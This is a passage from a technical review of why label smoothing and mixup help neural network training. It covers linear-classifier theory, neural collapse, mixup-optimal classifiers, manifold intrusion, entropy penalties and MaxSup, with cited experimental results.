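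The theorem's proof also applies to standard training, because ordinary cross-entropy is convex too. With unlimited Gaussian data whose classes overlap, both methods therefore lead to the same direction. This agrees with the earlier result that smoothing doesn't change the decisions when data are unlimited. The two methods differ on a finite training set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, where standard training leads to the direction with the widest margin instead.

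Beck and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, which drops the Gaussian assumption but requires the loss to be quadratic, (z − z\*)². The average loss is then σ² + (m − z\*)², where m and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the logits in the training set. The same argument applies because the loss depends only on m and σ. If there are fewer input features than examples, the best direction is again Fisher's, calculated from the training data, and z\* affects only the length of the weight vector.

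This fits a result by Hanselle and colleagues, who found that smoothing only rescales a linear predictor trained with squared error. Squared error already has a finite target, so smoothing has nothing to add.

Almost any smooth loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the result should hold approximately once the logits are close to that point. It is less clear how good the approximation is for label smoothing itself. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a logit two units below z\* adds about three times as much loss as one two units above it. The logits have to be fairly tightly clustered around z\* before this imbalance becomes negligible.

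If the approximation holds, accuracy should jump as soon as the strength rises above zero and then barely change. Beck and colleagues found roughly this in a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,500 examples and noise that had more extreme values than a Gaussian. Adding the penalty abruptly shifted the direction of the weights, which then stayed nearly constant and varied less the closer the noise was to Gaussian. The length of the weights kept changing. The translation scores of the original transformer follow a similar pattern, although three settings of one model are too few to establish a plateau.

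### Equations leave less room for noise

A finite target helps most when one direction in the input separates the classes perfectly and all the others are noise. Beck and colleagues model this case with a signal that has the same strength in every example. The classifier must find that signal among d inputs, using N examples.

Standard training only requires a positive logit for each of the N examples, which gives N inequalities. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier in high dimensions can almost always satisfy these inequalities when d/N is above one half, even if the labels are random. This point is called the interpolation threshold. Above it, noise alone can separate the training set. The maximum-margin solution uses some of that noise and makes mistakes on new data.

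With a finite target, the loss is lowest only when every logit equals z\*, which gives N equations. Weights that use only the signal satisfy all of them, since the signal is the same in every example. If d is smaller than N, there are more equations than unknowns, and no other weights satisfy them. Training that reaches the minimum therefore finds these weights, and accuracy on new data is perfect. If d is larger than N, some combinations of the noise inputs are zero in every training example. Training cannot remove weight from those combinations, so they can cause errors on new data. The threshold therefore moves from d/N = 1/2 to d/N = 1.

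With 2,000 examples and 1,400 inputs (a ratio of 0.7, which the paper uses repeatedly), the network can easily use noise to put every logit on the correct side of zero, but not to give them all the same value.

Keeping the logits finite is not enough for this effect. Beck and colleagues also trained the classifier with weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared weights, which likewise stops the logits from growing. Its accuracy stayed below 100 per cent between d/N = 1/2 and 1. They report only one penalty strength, but the proof suggests that the outcome differs because weight decay gives the examples no common logit to match. In a linear classifier, the penalty f(z) = z² is also a penalty on the weights, but it is stronger in directions where the data vary more, whereas weight decay is equally strong in every direction.

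Weak penalties take a long time to work. At d/N = 0.7, the classifier without a penalty overfitted and did not recover in runs of 200,000 steps. With a weak penalty, it at first overfitted in the same way, and its loss on new data rose. Much later it came to rely on the signal, and its accuracy on new data became perfect. This delayed generalisation, often called grokking, took ever longer as the penalty strength approached zero. While the logits are small, a weak penalty hardly changes the slope of the loss, so training first heads towards the maximum-margin solution. A ten-class classifier behaved the same way at a penalty strength of 0.04.

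### Noise in the signal, and a test on real features

In practice, the signal also varies between examples, so even the right direction no longer gives every example the same logit, and accuracy is no longer perfect. For a quadratic loss, the usual high-dimensional formula for Fisher's rule gives about 84 per cent accuracy at d/N = 0.7 when the noise in the signal is half as large as the signal, compared with nearly 98 per cent for the best possible linear classifier. A model can also overfit finite targets. In simulations, Beck and colleagues found that the training logits clustered more tightly than the noise in the signal should allow, because the weights cancelled that noise with chance patterns in the other inputs. The logits of new examples were more spread out.

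The penalised classifier still has one advantage. If d is below N, multiplying all the pure-noise inputs by ten doesn't change its accuracy, because dividing their weights by ten gives exactly the same logits. The maximum-margin solution does depend on the scale of the noise, because margin is measured per unit of weight and larger noise inputs can widen it with less weight. When d/N is above 1/2, the accuracy of standard training falls towards random guessing as the noise grows. The penalty improves accuracy when the noise outside the signal is strong and lowers it when that noise is weak.

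Beck and colleagues tested two of these predictions on features from a real network. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze it, and used the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer to describe CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these images and tested it on the other 9,000. Accuracy rose sharply when they added the penalty and then levelled off as they increased its strength. Next, they enlarged the part of each feature vector that lies outside the directions separating the class averages. This made the standard classifier much less accurate but harmed the penalised one less.

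This is encouraging, but all the experiments use the penalty z² in place of label smoothing, usually at a strength of 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.2, z\* is only about 0.67, which for two classes corresponds to label smoothing with ε of roughly 0.67, a larger value than people use in practice. In theory the strength should hardly matter, but the theory is least exact for small values.

The ratio of inputs to examples, d/N, is a bigger difficulty. With 512 features and 1,000 images, it is 0.51. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and trains on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so the ratio is below 0.002. A theory of the last layer alone would put ImageNet training far outside the range where the threshold matters. The whole network has about 25 million adjustable weights, which is plenty to fit noise, but most of them are in the layers that Beck and colleagues hold fixed. They name training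 the whole network as the main open problem.

### Neural collapse

Research on neural collapse starts from the opposite simplification and lets the features move freely. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described the phenomenon in 2020. When training continues after a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, its last-layer features tend towards a very regular arrangement:

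- All the examples of a class move towards the same point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With three classes they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The weights that the last layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.

The network then in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

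Standard training leads to this arrangement too. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) analyses a simplified network in which the features of each training example are free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. Gradient descent with very small steps then moves towards the smallest weights and features that separate the classes by a given margin, and the best solution to that problem is neural collapse. The paper also proves that the only other points where training could stall are saddle points, where some direction still lowers the loss. So when the features can move, the solution with the widest margin also has the tightest clusters, and label smoothing can only change how quickly and how completely a network reaches it.

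Guo et al. (2025), in *Cross Entropy Versus Label Smoothing*, measured both. They trained networks with one-hot labels or with smoothing (ε = 0.05) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a small image dataset with ten classes. To measure collapse within classes, they divided the spread of the features inside each class by the spread between the class means. They also measured how far the network was from the evenly spaced arrangement.

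The smoothed networks approached collapse sooner and ended closer to it on both measures, and their training and test errors also fell faster. At the same tightness within classes, the smoothed networks had more evenly spaced class means. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* had already shown pictures of such tight clusters in 2019.

Very small and very large values of the smoothing strength ε weakened the collapse and raised the test error, but the collapse and the error were both surprisingly stable for ε between 0.02 and 0.8. This plateau, in networks that learned their own features, resembles the one that Beck and colleagues predict.

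Guo et al. also found the exact solution of the free-feature model, assuming classes of equal size and at least as many features as classes. Every example has the same logit gap,

g = ln(K/(c + ε) − K + 1),

where c measures the combined strength of the penalties on the weights and features and grows with the size of the dataset. With c = 0, this is the finite gap derived above. If c + ε is 1 or more, the penalties win and all the logits are zero.

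Because c and ε appear only as a sum, a stronger weight penalty with one-hot labels can produce exactly the same final logits as label smoothing. This requires features that can take any value, so that every example of a class can reach the same logit under either method. Weight decay was no substitute for label smoothing in the linear classifier because its features were fixed. The examples of a class then can't all reach the same logit, and the two methods lead to different logits. Real networks lie somewhere between these cases, so it is hard to say how much of label smoothing's effect a well-chosen weight penalty could reproduce.

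To explain the faster convergence, Guo et al. compare the curvature of the loss in different directions around the solution. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, ignoring directions in which the loss is flat, is called the condition number, and gradient descent usually converges faster when it is small. They prove that it equals K times the predicted probability of the correct class. Smoothing lowers that probability, so it always lowers the condition number.

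But for ten classes and negligible weight penalties, smoothing with ε = 0.05 reduces the condition number only from about 10 to 9.55, which could hardly produce a large difference in speed. The curvature itself is a likelier cause. In their formulas, the curvature is proportional to the probability of a wrong class, which stays at 0.005 with smoothing and falls almost to zero without it. The one-hot loss therefore becomes nearly flat long before training reaches its end point, while the smoothed loss still slopes clearly on both sides of the target.

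It is still uncertain whether faster and fuller collapse improves accuracy on new data. Guo et al. suggest that evenly spaced class means help a network generalise, and that too much tightening within classes makes it overfit. Label smoothing increases both the even spacing and the tightening, so by their account it has a drawback as well as a benefit. Zhou et al. regard the tight clusters as a defect because they erase differences between members of the same class.

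The free-feature model can't settle whether label smoothing helps generalisation, because it contains no inputs. It describes how training arranges the features of the training examples, and a network that had memorised random labels could reach the same arrangement. The linear theory does make predictions about new data, but only for features that are already trained.

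## View one, for mixup: the network fits a new function between examples

Mixup mainly adds targets on the line segments between training examples, where standard training leaves the network's output unconstrained, whereas label smoothing changes the targets at the examples themselves. According to this view, mixup improves generalisation because the network learns a function that changes gradually from one class to another.

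Zhang and colleagues expected gradual change to reduce the erratic predictions that networks make away from their training data. They tested two CIFAR-10 networks on mixes of training images and counted a miss whenever the predicted class was neither of the two in the mix. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses, and its output changed less steeply with the input. Because it had trained on such mixes, the test confirms that mixup changes the function between examples. It doesn't show that this change improves accuracy on real photographs. Mixing only images of the same class did not produce the same gains, so the segments between images of different classes seem to matter most.

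### The best output at each point

Many different mixes can fall near the same point, and their targets may differ. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the single output that minimises their average loss is the average of their targets.

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, turned this into a formula. Take a point x and a small radius r, and collect every combination of two examples and a mixing weight that lands within r of x. Then

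h(x) = the average of λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ over all these combinations.

For a single class k, this is

hₖ(x) = (Aₖ + Bₖ) / T,

where T is the probability that a random mix lands within r of x. Aₖ is the part of T that comes from pairs in which both examples belong to class k. Bₖ comes from pairs with only one example of class k, and each such pair counts in proportion to that example's weight in the mix.

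Shrinking r to zero gives the mixup-optimal classifier. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that no continuous function has a lower mixup loss. The formula only covers points that can be produced by mixing training examples, so mixup constrains the output elsewhere no more than standard training does.

The optimal function can have sudden jumps. Suppose class 1 has two examples, at the top and bottom of a cross, and class 2 has two, at the left and right. Mixing the two examples of a class gives that class as the target all along the line segment between them. The two segments meet at the centre, where their targets conflict, so the best output there is one half for each class. Everywhere else on the segments, the best output is full certainty in the segment's class. Conflicting targets like these act like label noise, which matters most when training runs for very long.

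The original examples are a special case because each has a 1/n² chance of being mixed with itself, which reproduces it exactly. Other mixes land within a distance r of it only for some values of λ, and the probability of this falls to zero as r shrinks. A classifier whose output could change arbitrarily fast would therefore always fit the original labels. Real networks are continuous, so nearby targets also affect the output at an example. The radius r roughly represents how quickly a network's output can change.

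### Three points on a line

Chidambaram and colleagues show that mixup can make a network misclassify its own training data. Their dataset has one input variable and three examples, at 0, 1 and 2, with classes 1, 2 and 1, so the middle example lies halfway between two examples of the other class.

| Pair | Chance of drawing it | When the mix lands near 1 | Target there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 1/9 | always | class 2 |
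| 0 with 2 | 2/9 | when λ is close to one half | class 1 |
| 1 with 0 or 2 | 4/9 | when 1 has nearly all the weight | almost entirely class 2 |

The remaining pairs, 0 with itself and 2 with itself, never land near 1. With a large α, almost every λ is close to one half. The pairs in the last row then land near 0.5 or 1.5, so they no longer affect the best output near 1, but nearly every mix of 0 with 2 lands there. These mixes are twice as common as the middle example paired with itself, so the best output near 1 gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which is wrong.

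For smaller α, let q be the probability that λ lies within r/2 of one half. If we ignore the last row, the probability of class 1 is 2q/(1 + 2q), which exceeds one half exactly when q does.

To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. At the middle point, it gave class 1 a probability of 0.156 for α = 1, 0.603 for α = 32 and 0.650 for α = 128, so it classified the point correctly at α = 1 and wrongly at the two larger values. With a radius of 0.12, chosen to match the first probability, the formula fits the other two well, giving 0.57 and 0.65.

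Having more examples, like a large α, can make it harder for mixup to fit the training data. The chance of drawing a given example with itself falls with the square of the number of examples, from 1/9 with three examples to 1/100 with ten. With ten equally spaced points on a line, mixup left training errors even at α = 1, both when the points alternated between two classes and when each had its own class. In the two-class version, standard training did not fit all the points either, so the small network was part of the difficulty.

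### When mixup still fits the original labels

The middle point causes trouble because it lies on a segment whose target differs from its own label. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if this never happens, the mixup-optimal classifier gives every training example a probability of 1 for its correct class and has no jumps at the examples. Their condition is that no training example lies strictly between two others if at least one of those two belongs to a different class from its own. An example can lie between two members of its own class because the target there is its own label.

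Three photographs almost never lie exactly on a line in a space with thousands of pixel values. But a mix can still conflict with a real example if it comes so close that the network can't give the two different outputs. To check for this, Chidambaram and colleagues used a fifth of each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They created one epoch's worth of nearly half-and-half mixes and measured the distance from each mix to the training images of all classes except the two in the mix. The smallest distances were 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. A conflict would require a distance far below 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change. Estimates of L for deep networks are large, so 1/L is small and the measured distances are well above it.

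The training results are consistent with this. When ResNet-18 was trained for 50 epochs at α = 1024, which makes almost every mix half-and-half, its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of standard training on all three datasets, even though an epoch of mixup contains on average only one example mixed with itself. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that the midpoints of six or more random points almost always determine the points. The mixes therefore contain enough information to recover the originals, although the proof does not explain why gradient descent would recover them.

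The distance check leaves out the two classes being mixed, so it misses cases where a mix of a cat and a dog comes close to another dog, which the condition also forbids. It also doesn't cover ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues found that half-and-half mixing considerably raised the error on real training images. Conflicts needn't be the cause, since the network may be too small to fit both the mixed images and the real ones.

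### Manifold intrusion

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, had given conflicts a larger role. They call the set of all valid inputs, such as all images of real digits, the data manifold. Mixup normally constrains the network outside this set, where inputs have no correct label. Manifold intrusion occurs when a mixed input falls inside the set and its target differs from its true label. In their MNIST example, a 1 laid over a 5 can look like an 8, but its target is half 1 and half 5.

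Intrusion, where a mixed input coincides with a valid one, provably causes underfitting. Every valid input has exactly one correct class, so a perfect classifier outputs a one-hot vector there. But a mix of examples from two different classes has a soft target, and no function can match both targets at the same input.

Guo and colleagues tested mixup with its default setting on eight image datasets, and on four of them it did no better than standard training. The error rose from 0.52 to 0.57 per cent on MNIST, from 7.7 to 7.9 on a fifth of CIFAR-10, from 28.5 to 29.4 on a fifth of CIFAR-100 and from 53.0 to 54.9 on low-resolution ImageNet. The first two differences are small enough to be noise. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain, because a network trained on less data should overfit more and so benefit more from mixup.

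The proposed remedy, AdaMixUp, uses an extra network to choose a range of mixing weights for each pair. Another part learns to distinguish mixes from real images, and training favours ranges whose mixes this part can recognise. AdaMixUp had a lower error than plain mixup on all eight datasets, for example 3.5 instead of 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Without the part that recognises mixes, the error on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0 to 24.8 per cent.

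These gains are weaker evidence for intrusion than they appear. AdaMixUp also trains on the unmixed images, which could account for some of the improvement. The weights it learned on MNIST and both full CIFAR datasets were on average very close to one half. If half-and-half mixes often collided with real images, AdaMixUp should have learned to avoid them. Chidambaram and colleagues likewise dispute that conflicts explain poor results at high α on these benchmarks. The mixes were also far from the test images, with smallest distances of 11.9 on MNIST, 22.1 on CIFAR-10 and 15.1 on CIFAR-100. A faint 1 over a faint 5 may look like an 8 to a person, but its pixels can still differ enough from those of every real 8 for a network to tell them apart.

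Conflicts may be more common in text, where mixup averages the vectors that represent sentences. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an existing language model to turn these averages back into sentences, after training a small adaptor to convert them into inputs for the model. In a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, an equal mix of a question about what the Milky Way is (a description) and one about the year of Mercury's discovery (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for neither. When another language model judged whether the mixed labels were appropriate for a sample of 100 generated sentences, conflicts were most frequent where the two original sentences had similar weights. Replacing the mixed labels with new one-hot labels for the generated sentences improved accuracy.

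However, the method may exaggerate the problem. A language model writes a fluent sentence from any vector, and a fluent question usually has one clear type, so the sentence can seem to belong to a single class even if the averaged vector lies between classes.

Another remedy is Local Mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), which favours mixing nearby examples. The segments between them are short and leave less room for a conflict, but the method constrains the network less in the wide gaps between classes.

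### Wider margins

Fitting the training labels is only a precondition for generalisation. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a result about points near the training data. Suppose every segment that joins two training examples and passes through x has at least one end in class k, and x is closer to that end whenever the other end is in a different class. The mixup-optimal classifier then assigns x to class k. The distance from such a point to the nearest example of its own class can be almost half the smallest distance between the classes. The boundary can therefore run midway between the classes and follow their shape, even where a straight boundary would have to pass closer to some examples.

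They illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points. A small network with standard training separated the crescents with a nearly straight line, using little more than the horizontal position. With mixup, at both α = 1 and α = 1024, the boundary curved between them. When the crescents were closer together, standard training also produced a more curved boundary, because a straight line could no longer separate them.

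Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where an image had to change more to cross a mixup network's boundary than a standard network's. But the theorem covers only points on the segments, and a new photograph almost never lies on one. The network still has to extend the function to the rest of the space, and the theorem doesn't determine how.

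### When mixup finds the same linear classifier

Mixup sometimes has no effect on a linear classifier's decisions. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two classes and inputs of pure Gaussian noise, with far more input dimensions than training examples. For n examples, the number of dimensions d must exceed 10n ln n + n − 1, which is about 70,000 when n is 1,000. With high probability, the maximum-margin classifier, which standard training approaches, then gives all the training examples logits of the same size, +k for one class and −k for the other.

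On a segment between two examples of opposite classes, the logit of such a classifier is (2λ − 1)k. This expression is the same for every pair, so one value of k is best for all of them. Mixup therefore sets the size of the logits without changing the direction of the weights. Label smoothing also favours equal logits, so all three methods should make the same decisions here.

Hanselle and colleagues give an example in which mixup does change the weights. The input is either −1 or 1, and a quarter of the examples at −1 and three quarters of those at 1 are positive. Standard training matches these proportions with a weight of ln 3. Mixup leads to a smaller weight because the average target between the two inputs follows a straight line, while the classifier's output follows an S-curve that is too steep in the middle when the weight is ln 3. The boundary stays at 0, so the decisions are the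 same.

### When mixup needs far less data

Oh and Yun found a large difference between standard training and mixup when examples outnumber inputs. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix, Σ/κ, so a larger κ makes the clouds tighter and easier to separate. The best classifier is again Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, which gives less weight to noisy inputs. With unlimited data, both methods find this direction.

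With limited data, standard training suffers from what Oh and Yun call the curse of separability. When κ is large, all the examples lie close to their class means, and many boundaries separate them perfectly. The maximum-margin classifier then points roughly along μ and doesn't account for the differences in noise between inputs. Only rare examples near the best boundary could correct it. Standard training therefore needs a number of examples that grows at least exponentially with κ to get close to Fisher's direction. With mixup, a number proportional to κ² is enough.

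Mixup helps because it creates points near the boundary by combining examples from opposite sides. It also limits the weights. A half-and-half mix has a high loss if its logit is far from zero in either direction, so the size of the best weights changes little as κ grows. In standard training, the best weights grow in proportion to κ, and the loss becomes too flat for small samples to determine their direction. In simulations with 500 examples, mixup and standard training both found nearly the right direction at κ = 0.5, but only mixup did at κ = 2.

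The exponential saving in data applies to learning the direction of the boundary, but almost any reasonable direction classifies tight clouds well. For example, if two unrelated inputs both have mean 1, with standard deviations of 1/3 and 2/3, Fisher's rule classifies 99.96 per cent of new examples correctly, and equal weights, which correspond to the direction μ, classify 99.64 per cent correctly. Equal weights make nine times as many errors, but the difference in accuracy is only a third of a percentage point.

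Oh and Yun also analysed methods that, like CutMix, take each input value from one of the two examples. In their model, these methods need even less data than mixup but can converge to the wrong direction however much data they have. On real images, CutMix often matches or beats mixup, so the linear model must leave out something important about photographs. Oh and Yun suggest that CutMix may help by making useful features appear together more often.

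### Whether a straight line is a reasonable target

If a network fits mixup targets perfectly, its probabilities change linearly with λ between two examples of different classes, but its logits do not. The target probabilities are λ and 1 − λ, so the difference between the two logits should be ln(λ/(1 − λ)). This is 0 at the midpoint, 2.2 at λ = 0.9 and 4.6 at λ = 0.99, and its size grows without limit towards either end. *Position* (2026), which still lists linear behaviour between examples as a heuristic, proposes testing whether logits change roughly linearly with λ in large networks. With an exact fit, they would do so only in the middle of the segment.

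The network's internal layers don't have to become linear either. In *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022) found on three image datasets that mixup with labelled data made the intermediate layers less linear than ordinary training did. The network seems to produce simple outputs between examples through more complicated internal computation.

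People don't perceive mixed images linearly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 participants mixes of CIFAR-10 images, told them the two classes and asked for the proportions. The typical answer was correct at the midpoint but followed an S-curve elsewhere. Answers varied widely between images, and participants judged one equal mix of a bird and a cat to be 99 per cent bird.

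Labels based on these answers should train better networks if the target between examples has to match human perception. Collins and colleagues added 2,070 mixed images to 7,000 ordinary ones and measured how far the networks' predictions were from the spread of labels people gave to 3,000 test images. The cross-entropy was 2.02 without mixed images, 1.65 with mixup's labels and 1.78 with the participants' average proportions. The last two results are too close to rank with confidence, but the participants' proportions showed no improvement over mixup's labels. Labels that also included the participants' uncertainty did better, at 1.48.

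A second experiment used mixup throughout training, but replaced the straight line with an S-curve fitted to people's answers for each pair of classes. The cross-entropy was 1.16, compared with 1.15 for ordinary mixup. At least on these small images, a gradual change between classes seems to matter more than its exact shape. This makes the straight line a reasonable default, provided the mixes aren't too close to real examples with other labels.

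## View two: the changed labels act as a penalty on the ordinary loss

Many techniques against overfitting add a penalty to the ordinary loss. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, which keeps the weights smaller but makes the fit slightly worse. On the second view, label smoothing and mixup are also such penalties, and soft targets are just a convenient way to write them. Label smoothing can be rewritten exactly as the ordinary loss plus a penalty in a few lines. Experiments also support this view, because some penalties that no fixed label can reproduce raise accuracy at least as much as the label changes they resemble.

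### The penalty inside label smoothing

A smoothed label is the weighted average (1 − ε)y + εu, where y is the one-hot label and u gives every class a probability of 1/K. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss splits in the same way. With CE(q, p) for the cross-entropy between a target q and an output p,

CE(smoothed label, p) = (1 − ε) CE(y, p) + ε CE(u, p).

The second term is lowest when the output is uniform. It equals a constant, ln K, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from u, where

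KL(a‖b) = a₁ ln(a₁/b₁) + … + a_K ln(a_K/b_K)

is zero if a and b are equal and positive otherwise. Apart from that constant and the overall scale, label smoothing is therefore ordinary training plus ε/(1 − ε) times KL(u‖p). At ε = 0.1 the penalty is one ninth of the divergence.

Zhou and colleagues derive a second split, in terms of logits. The log-probability of class k is its logit minus ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), and this last part is the same for every class. It cancels when one cross-entropy is subtracted from another, which leaves

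CE(smoothed label, p) = CE(y, p) + ε(z_y − z̄),

where z_y is the logit of the annotated class and z̄ is the average of all K logits. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 10 between the correct logit and the others, the extra term is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, while the ordinary loss is almost zero.

The gradient of the extra term pushes the correct logit down with constant strength ε(1 − 1/K), however confident the network is. The ordinary loss pushes the same logit up with strength 1 − p_y, which shrinks as p_y, the predicted probability of the annotated class, approaches 1. The two balance at p_y = 1 − ε + ε/K, or 0.91 in the ten-class example, which is the finite target of the first view.

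The term z_y − z̄ is an odd penalty. It is negative when the correct logit is below average, so it can lower the loss on an example the model misclassifies. It also depends on the label, whereas KL(u‖p) doesn't. The choice of penalty is therefore not unique, even for label smoothing alone.

### The confidence penalty and the direction of the divergence

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues rewards high output entropy with strength β, which is equivalent to adding β KL(p‖u) to the loss, up to a constant. Label smoothing uses the same divergence in the opposite direction, KL(u‖p), which weights all classes equally and grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so classes that the network has almost ruled out contribute little, and the divergence can't exceed ln K. The table shows both divergences for ten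 classes when the correct logit exceeds all the others by the same amount.

| Gap | KL(u‖p), label smoothing | KL(p‖u), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 15.70 | 2.30 |

The confidence penalty stops growing once the network is very confident. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total loss is still lowest at a finite gap, roughly 1/β, or 10 for β = 0.1. But with ten classes the loss there is only 0.00004 lower than at an infinite gap, so the penalty does very little to stop the gap from growing further.

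Pereyra and colleagues tested both methods on six benchmarks: two for images, two for speech recognition, one for translation and one for language modelling. Both improved strong existing models without changes to other settings. On MNIST, a small network trained with dropout gave nearly all classes a probability close to 0 or 1, while networks trained with either method gave more intermediate values. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues measured 76.58 per cent accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained with the confidence penalty (β = 0.1), against 76.41 with one-hot labels and 76.91 with label smoothing. The penalty's gain over one-hot labels is barely larger than the run-to-run variation. They used the recommended β without searching for a better one, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the penalty.

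Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, placed the two methods at opposite ends of a continuous family. Mix the uniform distribution and the output in proportions 1 − t and t, and write H for entropy. The penalty is then

[H((1 − t)u + tp) − (1 − t)H(u) − tH(p)] / (t(1 − t)).

As t approaches 1 this becomes KL(u‖p), and as t approaches 0 it becomes KL(p‖u). In experiments on translation and summarisation, the entropy of the trained model explained most of the differences in performance. How much a penalty spreads out the predictions seems to matter more than the choice of penalty, much as Beck and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

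Meister and colleagues nevertheless advise against label smoothing for generating text. Its penalty is infinite if any class has zero probability, so it rules out sparse outputs. A language model should be able to assign zero probability to most of its vocabulary at each step.

For images, the form of the penalty does matter in practice. Zhou and colleagues also tried penalising the squared size of all the logits. With a 200-epoch recipe, this raised the ResNet-50's accuracy slightly, to 76.73 per cent. With a 90-epoch recipe, it lowered accuracy from 76.44 to 74.21 per cent, while label smoothing still helped a little. A different penalty strength might have prevented that drop.

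### A part that helps and a part that harms

Writing the penalty in logits also shows what it does to mistakes. The difference z_y − z̄ is an average of the differences between the correct logit and each of the others, so Zhou and colleagues, in a paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, separate the classes below the correct one from those above it:

ε(z_y − z̄) = (ε/K) × [sum of (z_y − z_m) over classes m with lower logits] + (ε/K) × [sum of (z_y − z_n) over classes n with higher logits].

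The first sum is positive, and lowering it reduces the correct class's lead. They regard this as the useful part. The second sum exists only when the network is wrong. It is negative, so lowering it increases the wrong classes' lead.

MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalises the highest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class. The extra term in the loss becomes ε(z_max − z̄), which is identical to label smoothing's term on examples the network classifies correctly.

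Suppose there are ten classes, ε = 0.1, the correct logit is 2, one wrong logit is 5 and the other eight are 0. The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to each logit. Training lowers a logit when the derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative.

| Logit | One-hot label | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | −0.955 | −0.865 | −0.965 |
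| Leading wrong class | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.996 |

Label smoothing still corrects the mistake, though about a tenth more weakly on the correct logit. "Error amplification", Zhou and colleagues' name for the second sum, is therefore a bit strong. Most of the weakening in this example comes from the supposedly useful part, which accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09 change in the first row because it also pulls the correct logit down towards the eight classes below it.

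They tested the parts separately on DeiT-Small, without mixup or CutMix:

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 74.21 |
| Label smoothing | 75.91 |
| Useful part alone | 75.98 |
| Harmful part alone | 73.63 |
| MaxSup | 76.12 |

The useful part accounts for the whole gain from label smoothing. The evidence that the other part is harmful is weaker. When that part was tested alone, the sum was divided by the number of classes ahead of the correct one, not by K. If five of the 1,000 classes are ahead, this makes the term 200 times as strong as it is inside label smoothing. Removing the term from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

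MaxSup itself does better than that. In repeated runs, with a smoothing strength that rose during training, DeiT-Small reached 76.49 ± 0.12 per cent accuracy with MaxSup and 76.08 ± 0.16 with label smoothing. On the four convolutional networks, MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 0.8 points on ImageNet and by 0.2 to 0.8 on CIFAR-100. With the shorter 90-epoch recipe, the ImageNet advantage fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 points.

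### Why MaxSup has no fixed target

In ordinary cross-entropy, the target q in the derivative pₖ − qₖ stays the same throughout training. MaxSup's derivative can be written in the same form, but only if q changes with the network's prediction, so no single label produces this loss. While the network is right, q is the ordinary smoothed label, with 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. When it is wrong, the correct class gets 1.01, the leading wrong class gets −0.09 and the rest get 0.01 each. These numbers still add up to 1, but no softmax output can match them, because one is negative and another is above 1.

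MaxSup and label smoothing still share the same best output on a single training example. MaxSup's loss is higher by ε(z_max − z_y), which is never negative and is zero when the correct class has the largest logit, as it does where label smoothing's loss is lowest. The two methods differ only in how training approaches that output and in which output results when the network can't fit an example.

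Label smoothing and MaxSup also differ on ambiguous inputs. For the blurred picture described earlier (cat 0.7, dog 0.3), the best output under label smoothing is 0.64 and 0.28. Under MaxSup it is 0.61 and 0.31, because MaxSup takes its 0.1 from the leading class alone. If the true probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the best output under MaxSup is an exact tie at 0.46 each. MaxSup can therefore erase the order of the two leading classes when they are less than ε apart, whereas label smoothing always preserves the order of the classes. A real network would rarely see enough copies of such an input for this to matter.

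### Transfer to other datasets

Features that a network learns on one dataset are often useful on another. To test this, Zhou and colleagues froze ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new linear classifier on their features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4 per cent after standard training, 74.6 after label smoothing and 81.0 after MaxSup. When they searched a wider range of weight penalties for the new classifier, accuracy rose for all three and the differences shrank:

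| Dataset | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.74 | 90.14 | 91.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.35 | 71.28 | 73.93 |
| Birds (CUB) | 70.21 | 64.50 | 67.29 |
| Flowers | 90.96 | 84.84 | 88.84 |
| Food | 72.44 | 67.76 | 70.94 |
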